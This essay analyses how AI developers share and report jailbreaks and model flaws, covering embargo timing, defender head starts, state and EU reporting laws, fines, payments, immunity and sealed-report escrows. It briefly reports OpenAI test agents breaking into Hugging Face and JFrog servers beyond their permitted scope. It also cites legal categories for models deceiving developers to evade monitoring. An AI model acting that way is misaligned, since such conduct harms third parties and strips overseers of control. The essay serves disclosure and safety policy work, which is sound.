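Google, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programs. Google objects that jailbreaks take long, cross-disciplinary work to fix. That is a reasonable objection for a program built to handle one bug at a time, but it doesn't explain why Google shouldn't receive the reports. Google instead directs people to feedback tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these tools and could flag a bad answer or report unlawful content, but could not describe the technique that produced it. As a Forum member, Google can still learn of jailbreaks from its competitors, but it has no suitable form for a researcher who finds one in Gemini.

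Among companies that make AI models, narrow reporting channels are a bigger problem than missing ones. Piao and colleagues found that only 8% of these companies had no way to report a vulnerability, but just 48% mentioned AI flaws or included AI products in their policies.

### Competition law

Competition law generally restricts what rivals can tell one another about matters such as prices and future products. A working jailbreak reveals little about either, but a report that an unreleased model can design malware gives competitors a rough idea of what the company is about to launch.

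The Forum says it designed its channel to comply with antitrust law. But in June 2026 Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on what security information companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and on when the public could obtain information that companies voluntarily give the government. The request suggests that members' lawyers still see some risk, but it doesn't show how much, because it comes from an industry body that would like its members to have as much legal protection as possible.

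Legal doubt of this kind discourages all developers from reporting, so a new member is unlikely to be much more willing than the others to report early. Clear legal guidance could therefore shorten the delay more than recruiting another member would.

Guidance would also have to cover exclusion, because competitors that jointly deny a rival useful security information could face an antitrust complaint for that alone, even if their only aim is to get the rival to contribute.

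### How long an embargo should last

The people who run a shared reporting channel have to decide how long to keep a finding confidential. The best-known analysis for software is *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008). *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) summarises its model, in which a coordinator chooses when to publish a flaw and the vendor chooses when to release a patch. The best deadline gives the vendor enough time to finish the patch but not enough to put it off.

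Suppose a patch that takes t weeks costs the vendor 64/t million dollars, because rushed work is more expensive. While the flaw is secret, attackers who find it independently cost users $1 million a week. If the coordinator publishes the flaw before the patch is ready, users' losses rise to $9 million a week. The vendor bears only a quarter of its users' losses.

| Deadline | Vendor finishes the patch | Cost of the patch ($m) | Harm to users ($m) | Total ($m) |
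|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate publication | 5.3 weeks | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| 4 weeks | 5.3 weeks | 12 | 16 | 28 |
| 8 weeks | 8 weeks | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| 13 weeks | 13 weeks | 4.9 | 13 | 17.9 |
| None | 16 weeks | 4 | 16 | 20 |

Without a deadline, the vendor takes 16 weeks because it ignores three quarters of the harm. With an eight-week deadline, it finishes on time because each week late would cost it $2.25 million, more than it could save by working more slowly. A four-week deadline is too short because the vendor would still take at least 5.3 weeks, even under threat of publication, leaving users exposed between publication and the fix.

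More frequent rediscovery shortens the best disclosure deadline, but only up to a point. If attackers who find the flaw independently cost users $4 million a week instead of $1 million, the best deadline falls from eight weeks to 5.3. Any shorter deadline would only publish the flaw before the patch exists. If AI tools also cut the cost of patching to a quarter, the best deadline halves to 2.7 weeks. The move from 90-day to 30-day deadlines therefore makes most sense if vendors are getting faster at fixing bugs and outsiders are getting faster at finding them.

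A jailbreak embargo can end sooner after a fix than a software embargo. A new classifier on the developer's servers protects every user at once, whereas Landolt and colleagues cite an average of about 63 days for software companies to deal with a known vulnerability. Downloadable models are an exception. The developer can't update the copies people already have, so for those copies no embargo is long enough to make publication safe.

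A jailbreak that works on several companies' models needs several fixes, and a deadline that suits one company may be too short for another. Waiting for the slowest company gives the finding more time to leak. If each developer has a 1% chance of leaking it in any week, two developers have about an 85% chance of keeping it secret for eight weeks, and six have about a 62% chance.

### Giving defenders the model first

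Landolt and colleagues argue that keeping individual flaws secret protects defenders less than it used to, because AI helps attackers find the same flaws and turn patches into attacks within hours. They use a game to study delaying attackers' access to the model itself. The developer of a new model can give only defenders access for a chosen number of weeks, release it to everyone at once, or withhold it from everyone.

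A defender and an attacker then compete over one to three software flaws for 48 weeks. The defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and release a patch, which about 11% of systems install each week. The attacker has to find the flaw and build an exploit, or work backwards from the released patch. Each side attempts one step a week, with a chance of success that depends on which model it has.

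Nobody can directly measure the chance of finding a flaw or building an exploit with an AI model, so Landolt and colleagues had five simulated security experts, all running on GPT-5.1, estimate it from benchmark results. With Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the estimated chance of finding a flaw in a given week is 31%, and the estimated chance of building an exploit is 26%. With the older Claude Opus 4.6, the estimates are 22% and 14%.

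The average wait for a step, in weeks, is one divided by its weekly chance of success. An attacker with Mythos Preview therefore needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or 7.1 weeks, to develop an exploit. A defender with the same model needs 10.2 weeks to release a patch. An attacker who still has Opus 4.6 needs 11.7 weeks to develop an exploit. On average, the exploit comes about three weeks before the patch if both sides get the new model together, but the patch comes first if only the defender has it.

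Giving both the attacker and the defender better models did little for the defender. As both moved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's losses fell only from 13.8 to 13.2. A loss of 1 is the damage from one completely unprotected flaw in one week. Losses fell to 9.5 when the attacker stayed on Opus 4.6. Landolt and colleagues attribute the defender's small gain to its longer list of steps. But their estimates imply that with GPT-4o the defender would release a patch in about 35 weeks and the attacker would need 39, so the attacker's lead is recent and depends on how quickly each ability improves.

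With two flaws, the best head start for defenders was 24 weeks, which cut the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. With one flaw, it was typically 12 weeks. Landolt and colleagues repeated the calculation 150 times for each of four moves from one model to the next, randomly varying the chances of success to allow for errors in the estimates. A head start was best in 80% to 95% of the runs.

The case for some head start is stronger than the case for 24 weeks. The best length depends on how much the developer loses from each week's delay. Landolt and colleagues had no data on this loss, so they set it at 0.05, a twentieth of the weekly damage from an unprotected flaw. They chose that value from a range in which a head start of intermediate length is best. Some head start was worthwhile at every value they examined, but the best length varied. The five simulated experts also share one underlying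 model and may share its mistakes. If they do, varying their estimates at random understates the uncertainty.

The developer in the game also counts the defender's losses as fully its own, which a real developer would not do. Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that a real developer might therefore choose too short a head start.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing let selected partners use Mythos Preview before its public release to give defenders a head start. Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, about ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6. This shows that defenders can make good use of early access, but it doesn't show how many attacks that access prevented.

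The game has only one developer, but a rival that releases an equally capable model ends the head start for everyone. If the hazard rate of such a release is 5% a week, a planned 24-week head start has about a 30% chance of lasting to the end, and defenders get 14 weeks on average. The first developer would also lose customers to the rival while its own model was restricted, so it has reason to release early. Developers could prevent this by agreeing on release dates, but competition authorities would probably object to that much more strongly than to sharing a jailbreak.

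## Legal deadlines, immunity and other ways to bring reports forward

A member of a voluntary channel can keep a finding to itself for as long as it likes. Several governments have now set legal deadlines for reporting, though mostly for incidents that have already done harm. Three other methods come from other fields: paying the first company to report, protecting it from punishment, and holding its report under seal until a second company comes forward.

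### What the laws require

In the United States, state laws set the deadlines. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report any "critical safety incident" involving their own models. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) define such incidents the same way. The Illinois governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

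The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) specifies the number of days. Companies can decline to sign the code and show that they comply with the Act in other ways, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, but the Georgetown research centre CSET notes that regulators will presume that a company following the code complies. A separate EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers software and connected devices in general. Its reporting duties, which the law firm Taylor Wessing lists, began on September 11, 2026.

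| Law | What a company must report | To whom | How fast | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California (in force) | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, New York (from January 1, 2027) | Critical safety incidents | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
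| SB 315, Illinois (from January 1, 2027) | Critical safety incidents | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| AI Act and code of practice, EU | Serious incidents | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 2 to 15 days from awareness, depending on the harm | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
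| Cyber Resilience Act, EU | Vulnerabilities that attackers are using, and severe security incidents | National response team and the EU cybersecurity agency | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the developer may then report to any suitable authority, such as the police. The reporting duty applies to every developer above the computing threshold, but the states can fine only those with annual revenue above $500 million.

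### Flaws that have not hurt anyone

Most of the findings that developers might share are outside the state laws. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm:

- death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
- death or injury after a developer loses control of a model
- harm from a catastrophe, meaning a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage

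The fourth kind, which requires no harm, covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Such behaviour doesn't count if it occurs in a test designed to provoke it.

None of these covers a jailbreak that testers have found but nobody has misused, or a test showing that a model could help someone make a weapon. A developer has no duty to report a flaw in a rival's model. SB 53 was already in force in June 2026, but on the known facts it did not require Anthropic or Amazon to report the Fable 5 jailbreak.

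News of a dangerous capability reaches the states more slowly. Large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a model. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks of using models internally, normally every three months, so the state may not learn of an assessment completed the day after one summary until three months later. California lets the company specify a different schedule, while New York's office must agree to one.

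The EU code comes closest to covering a finding that has caused no harm. Before releasing a model, a signatory must give the AI Office a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. It must update that report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation. A universal jailbreak could undermine it if the explanation relied on the safeguards the jailbreak defeats. The signatory must finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time" and then give the AI Office access to it within five business days. The code therefore sets no fixed limit on the delay between discovery and report, which is the period that matters most in the timing models.

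The code lists near misses involving "the model or a similar model" as one reason for an update, so a developer could owe the AI Office an update because of one at a rival. This is the kind of link the Frontier Model Forum warns against, since a member that learns of a near miss through the Forum's channel might then have to tell a regulator. The requirement applies only if the near miss materially undermines the company's own case for safety, but lawyers may disagree about when that happens, and a cautious company might prefer not to hear about near misses at its rivals.

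The Cyber Resilience Act requires a report once attackers have used a vulnerability, even if nobody knows of any damage. Its definition of a severe incident also includes events that are only capable of compromising important data or functions, according to Kennedys' *Comparative overview of reporting requirements under EU data protection and cybersecurity laws*. But the duty doesn't cover a flaw that only testers have used, and it is unclear whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability, because legislators wrote the law mainly with ordinary software bugs in mind. The duty falls on the product's maker, not on whoever finds the flaw. If OpenAI's agents had exploited JFrog's package server after September 11, any duty to report the flaw would have fallen on JFrog.

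### When the clock starts

The Hugging Face break-in shows how much the date of discovery matters. It injured nobody, so it could be a critical safety incident under SB 53 only if OpenAI's agents had deceived the company to get around its controls. Lawyers could argue about whether it qualifies, since the agents were being tested on hacking rather than on deceiving their developer.

If it did count, the 15-day deadline would have depended on when OpenAI discovered the incident. If that was July 20, when its staff linked an internal alert to Hugging Face, the deadline would have been August 4, two weeks after its public announcement on July 21. If it was July 5, when the company opened a security incident over the crashed server, the deadline would have been July 20. Under New York's 72-hour rule, the two deadlines would have been July 23 and July 8. The EU code allows five days to report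 a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when a company becomes aware that its model was involved, so OpenAI would probably have had until July 25.

Laws in New York and Illinois are meant to stop a developer from delaying the 72-hour reporting deadline by declining to conclude that an incident has occurred. The 72 hours begin once the developer has learned enough facts to support a reasonable belief that one has. But neither law specifies whose knowledge counts. At OpenAI in June 2026, the relevant facts were spread among employees who had not compared them.

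Regulators may also find it hard to check when a company learned of an incident. The three states require a report to include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model, but not the date the company found out. New York's office can add reporting requirements by regulation, so it could ask for that date without a new law.

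The laws require little at first, which eases the Forum's reasonable concern that short deadlines produce premature and unreliable reports if companies are expected to have already worked out the cause. The states require only a "short and plain statement" and let developers amend it. Signatories to the EU code can leave the root cause analysis out of their first report. They then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

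### What a deadline does to waiting

A deadline's effect depends on whether a rival's report counts for everyone. In the earlier example, six developers share a flaw, reporting costs $8 million, each developer suffers $1 million of harm a week, and the first report takes 6.7 weeks on average.

Suppose a law requires every developer that knows of the flaw to report it within 15 days, whatever the others do. Each will then have to pay the $8 million, so waiting for a rival to report saves nothing and lets the harm continue. All six do best to report at once.

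If one report satisfies the law for everybody, then until the last day each developer stands to gain as much from a rival's report as it did without the law, so each reports at the same random rate as before. If nobody has reported by the last day, all six report that day, provided the fine is large enough that none will risk relying on another to report.

| Deadline | Average wait for the first report | Chance that nobody reports before the last day |
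|---|---|---|
| None | 47 days | Not applicable |
| 15 days | 12.8 days | 73% |
| 72 hours | 2.9 days | 94% |

In this version, most first reports arrive on the last day. The public gains from the shorter wait, but each developer still expects to lose $8 million, the cost of reporting on the first day, because duplicate reports cost the six developers as much as they save from reduced harm.

The state laws place the duty on each developer separately, which is the faster arrangement. If a legislature extended them to shared jailbreaks, an office could receive six full reports of the same flaw. The office could let developers that report after the first file only a short confirmation, but that would give them a reason to wait again. If a confirmation cost $2 million, a developer would save $6 million by waiting for a rival to report first.

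Even with separate duties, a developer may wait until the deadline if the harm falls mostly on others. If a flaw costs a company $100,000 a week, but each week's delay is worth $500,000 because it keeps engineers working on a product launch, the company will report on the last day it can.

A prompt report may also do little to help other developers. The state laws exempt incident reports from public records requests, and they let officials share the reports with other government bodies but don't provide for sending them to rivals. The laws also require yearly publication of anonymized, combined information, but that is little use to another developer with the same weakness. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish this information from January 1, 2027, and New York follows in 2028 and Illinois in 2029.

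### The incentive not to look

If the reporting deadline runs from when a developer learns of an incident, the developer can avoid the duty to report by not investigating. Suppose a search of old records has a one-in-four chance of finding a reportable incident, and that finding one lets the developer fix the cause and save $5 million. Without a duty to report, the search is worth $1.25 million on average. If the developer must also make a report that costs it $8 million, each discovery leaves it $3 million worse off, and the search loses $750,000 on average, before counting staff time.

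Anthropic did search its test records after the Hugging Face break-in, but a company under less scrutiny might decide differently.

The EU code deals with this by requiring signatories to look for incidents in sources such as media and police reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must also tell users and other outsiders how to report an incident. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* gives the Commission's reason, which is that early signs are often scattered and are easily lost or overwritten before the company knows an incident has occurred. OpenAI lost its agents' messages in this way.

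California and Illinois rely more on employees. Both forbid developers to retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities. Large developers must also have an anonymous channel for internal reports and share those reports with directors and officers at least every three months. Such a channel might have brought together what different people at OpenAI knew in June, though perhaps not before the break-in. The RAISE Act has no equivalent section. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028. Auditors will check whether a company follows its published safety framework, including its procedure for identifying incidents, but the law doesn't require them to check that the company reported every incident.

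### A $1 million fine and an $8 million report

The fines in the state laws are small compared with what a report could cost. Suppose New York extended the RAISE Act to cover shared flaws, and reporting one would cost a developer $8 million. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so the developer would pay less by staying silent even if it were certain to be caught.

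According to eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*, Governor Kathy Hochul at first proposed cutting the RAISE Act's penalties from $10–30 million to $1 million and extending the deadline from 72 hours to 15 days. The final law kept the 72 hours but set the maximum fine for a first violation at $1 million. With a $10 million fine, a report that cost the developer $8 million would be worth making if the chance of getting caught for not reporting was at least 80%. With a $30 million fine, it would be worth making at 27%. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $600 million for a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, so a 1.3% chance of paying it would outweigh the cost of the report.

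These comparisons understate the pressure to comply. A lawsuit by an attorney general is public and could drive away a company's customers and help other plaintiffs. Many companies also obey reporting laws without calculating the odds. But the fine matters most when a report would be very expensive and the finding is unlikely to come out, which is also when a developer is most tempted to stay silent.

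### Paying the first reporter

A payment to the first reporter makes reporting cheaper instead of making silence dearer. If the first reporter receives s, its cost falls from c to c − s, and the average delay becomes

(n − 1)(c − s)/(nd).

With the same six developers and a payment of $6 million to the one that reports, the delay falls from 6.7 weeks to 1.7. The developers could finance this themselves by each paying $1 million into a fund whenever one of them reported. The reporter's net cost would then be 8 − 6 + 1, or $3 million. Each developer's expected loss would fall from $8 million to $3 million, so all six would gain by joining.

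If the payment is above $8 million, developers race to report first. A payment of $10 million gives the first reporter a profit of $2 million, so each developer has reason to report before it has finished checking.

The most serious difficulty is that whoever sets the payment can't see the developers' costs. If costs are uniformly distributed between zero and $20 million, there is an 88% chance that at least one of six developers has a cost below $6 million (1 − 0.7⁶). That developer would profit from being first and might rush out a poor report. It would probably have reported fairly soon even without the payment. A larger payment would attract more reluctant developers but also make a race more likely.

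Two rules would reduce the problem. The fund could pay only after the recipients had reproduced the flaw, which would remove the reward for an unfounded claim. It could also pay the full amount to everyone who reports within about two weeks of the first report, so that a developer gains nothing by reporting a day earlier. The second rule would be expensive, because paying six reporters $10 million each would cost $60 million. A $10 million payment could offset engineers' time and some embarrassment, but not the losses from an order like the one against Fable 5.

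### Immunity for the first reporter

If a developer mainly fears government punishment, the government can make reporting less risky by promising immunity. Competition authorities do this with cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree to fix prices or divide up markets. Since 1993 the US Department of Justice has offered immunity from criminal prosecution to the first member to report a cartel before an investigation begins. Later members can't get the same deal, so even if they would all prefer to stay silent, each has to worry that another will report first.

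Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, compared the number of cartels the department discovered before and after the change. Discoveries rose around the time of the new policy and then fell below their earlier level, as one would expect if immunity first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged companies from forming new ones. This evidence is indirect because nobody can count the cartels that stayed hidden.

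*Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2012) reports more mixed results from a laboratory experiment in which subjects played companies that could agree on prices and report one another. Immunity discouraged subjects from forming cartels but made the surviving cartels more stable. When subjects also received a reward for reporting, they reported cartels systematically and prices fell.

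The comparison with AI is limited because each member of a cartel has committed a serious offence and can prove that the others did too, whereas a developer that finds a jailbreak has usually broken no law and needs no pardon. In the example where reporting costs $8 million, if immunity removed $5 million of legal and regulatory risk, reporting would still cost $3 million. Developers would race to report only if each expected to lose more than $3 million by knowing of the flaw and letting a rival report it first. Even if New York applied its fines to such silence, the maximum for a later violation would be $3 million, so the expected fine would only match the remaining cost if the developer was certain to be caught. First-reporter immunity therefore needs much larger penalties for developers that knew of the flaw but did not report it first.

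None of the three state laws currently offers immunity. New York and Illinois bar private lawsuits over violations of the acts themselves, but leave people's rights under other laws unchanged. Officials may also pass a report to other agencies, and the California and Illinois laws explicitly allow them to share it with the federal government. A developer's report to a state could therefore lead to federal action against its product.

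Immunity may also be unfair to victims. A company could sell a dangerous model, report it just ahead of a rival and escape responsibility for the damage. Lawmakers could limit this by barring prosecutors and plaintiffs from using the report as evidence, while still letting them bring a case using other evidence. The company would also remain liable for harm that it failed to prevent after reporting. Under a similar compromise in US cartel law, a company that receives immunity from prosecution still owes its victims damages, though a 2004 law lets it pay only their actual losses, instead of triple that amount, if it cooperates.

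### Punishment and silence

People learn not to report problems if they are punished for doing so. The Frontier Model Forum argues that information sharing quickly loses value when participants fear penalties or lawsuits, and there is good evidence of this effect in aviation.

In 2001 Denmark changed its law on reporting aviation incidents. The Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004) describes the new system as compulsory, confidential and non-punitive. Staff who reported an incident within 72 hours were generally safe from punishment, while failing to report was an offence. Danish air traffic controllers made 980 reports in the following year, up from 15 the year before. Reports of aircraft coming too close together rose less, from about 15 to between 40 and 50, so most of the new reports concerned other events, the near misses and early signs that AI regulators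 hear little about.

A law like Denmark's might have less effect on a company than on air traffic controllers, because a company has more to lose and has lawyers to advise it on what counts as an incident. A company could also report many trivial events to gain protection. Still, the Danish law both required reports and protected the people who made them, while the state AI laws keep the duty and the protection separate.

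Unlike cartel law, which protects only the first to report, the Danish approach protects everyone who reports in time. This suits an incident inside one company, where a race to report would achieve nothing because no rival has the same information. Immunity for only the first reporter makes more sense when several developers share a flaw, since protecting later reporters too would remove the developers' reason to hurry.

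### Sealed reports

An information escrow lets a company report without being the first to come forward. In *Information Escrows*, Ayres and Unkovic (2012) proposed that a trusted intermediary hold sealed allegations and release them only under conditions agreed in advance, such as a second allegation about the same person. One of their main examples was sexual harassment, where the first person to complain often takes the greatest risk.

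For AI developers, the intermediary would hold a sealed description of a jailbreak until another developer submitted a matching one or a set date passed. Suppose, as in the earlier example of a joint statement, that reporting alone costs a developer $8 million and reporting together costs each developer $5 million. If A and B have both found the jailbreak and each deposits a description, the escrow opens at once. They avoid the wait, and neither has to tell the other about the jailbreak beforehand.

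The release date is hard to choose. If B has made a deposit, A could stay out and let B's report open by itself on that date. A would then pay nothing for a report but would suffer $1 million of harm a week until then, so it deposits only if the date is more than five weeks away. But if only A knows about the flaw, a distant date just prolongs the harm.

With a release date six weeks away, A pays $5 million if B has also deposited the same finding. If B hasn't, A suffers $6 million of harm and then pays $8 million to report alone, a total of $14 million. Reporting openly at once costs $8 million, so the escrow is better only if A thinks there is at least a 67% chance that B has made a matching deposit. A could avoid the wait if the intermediary told it immediately whether there was a match and let it withdraw, but developers could then use deposits to find out what their rivals know.

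The intermediary would also have to decide whether two descriptions match. Many jailbreaks combine the same few techniques, so a strict test would miss related findings, while a loose one would open reports that have little in common. A collection of unfixed jailbreaks would also be an obvious target for thieves.

The greatest weakness is that a finding known to only one company stays hidden while users are exposed. One solution is for the intermediary to send the technique to every affected developer immediately and withhold only the reporter's name, either until a second company comes forward or permanently. This would work well for a jailbreak, because a set of prompts need not identify the people who wrote it. It would not work for a dangerous capability in an unreleased model, because few companies could have built such a model and rivals could probably guess which one did.
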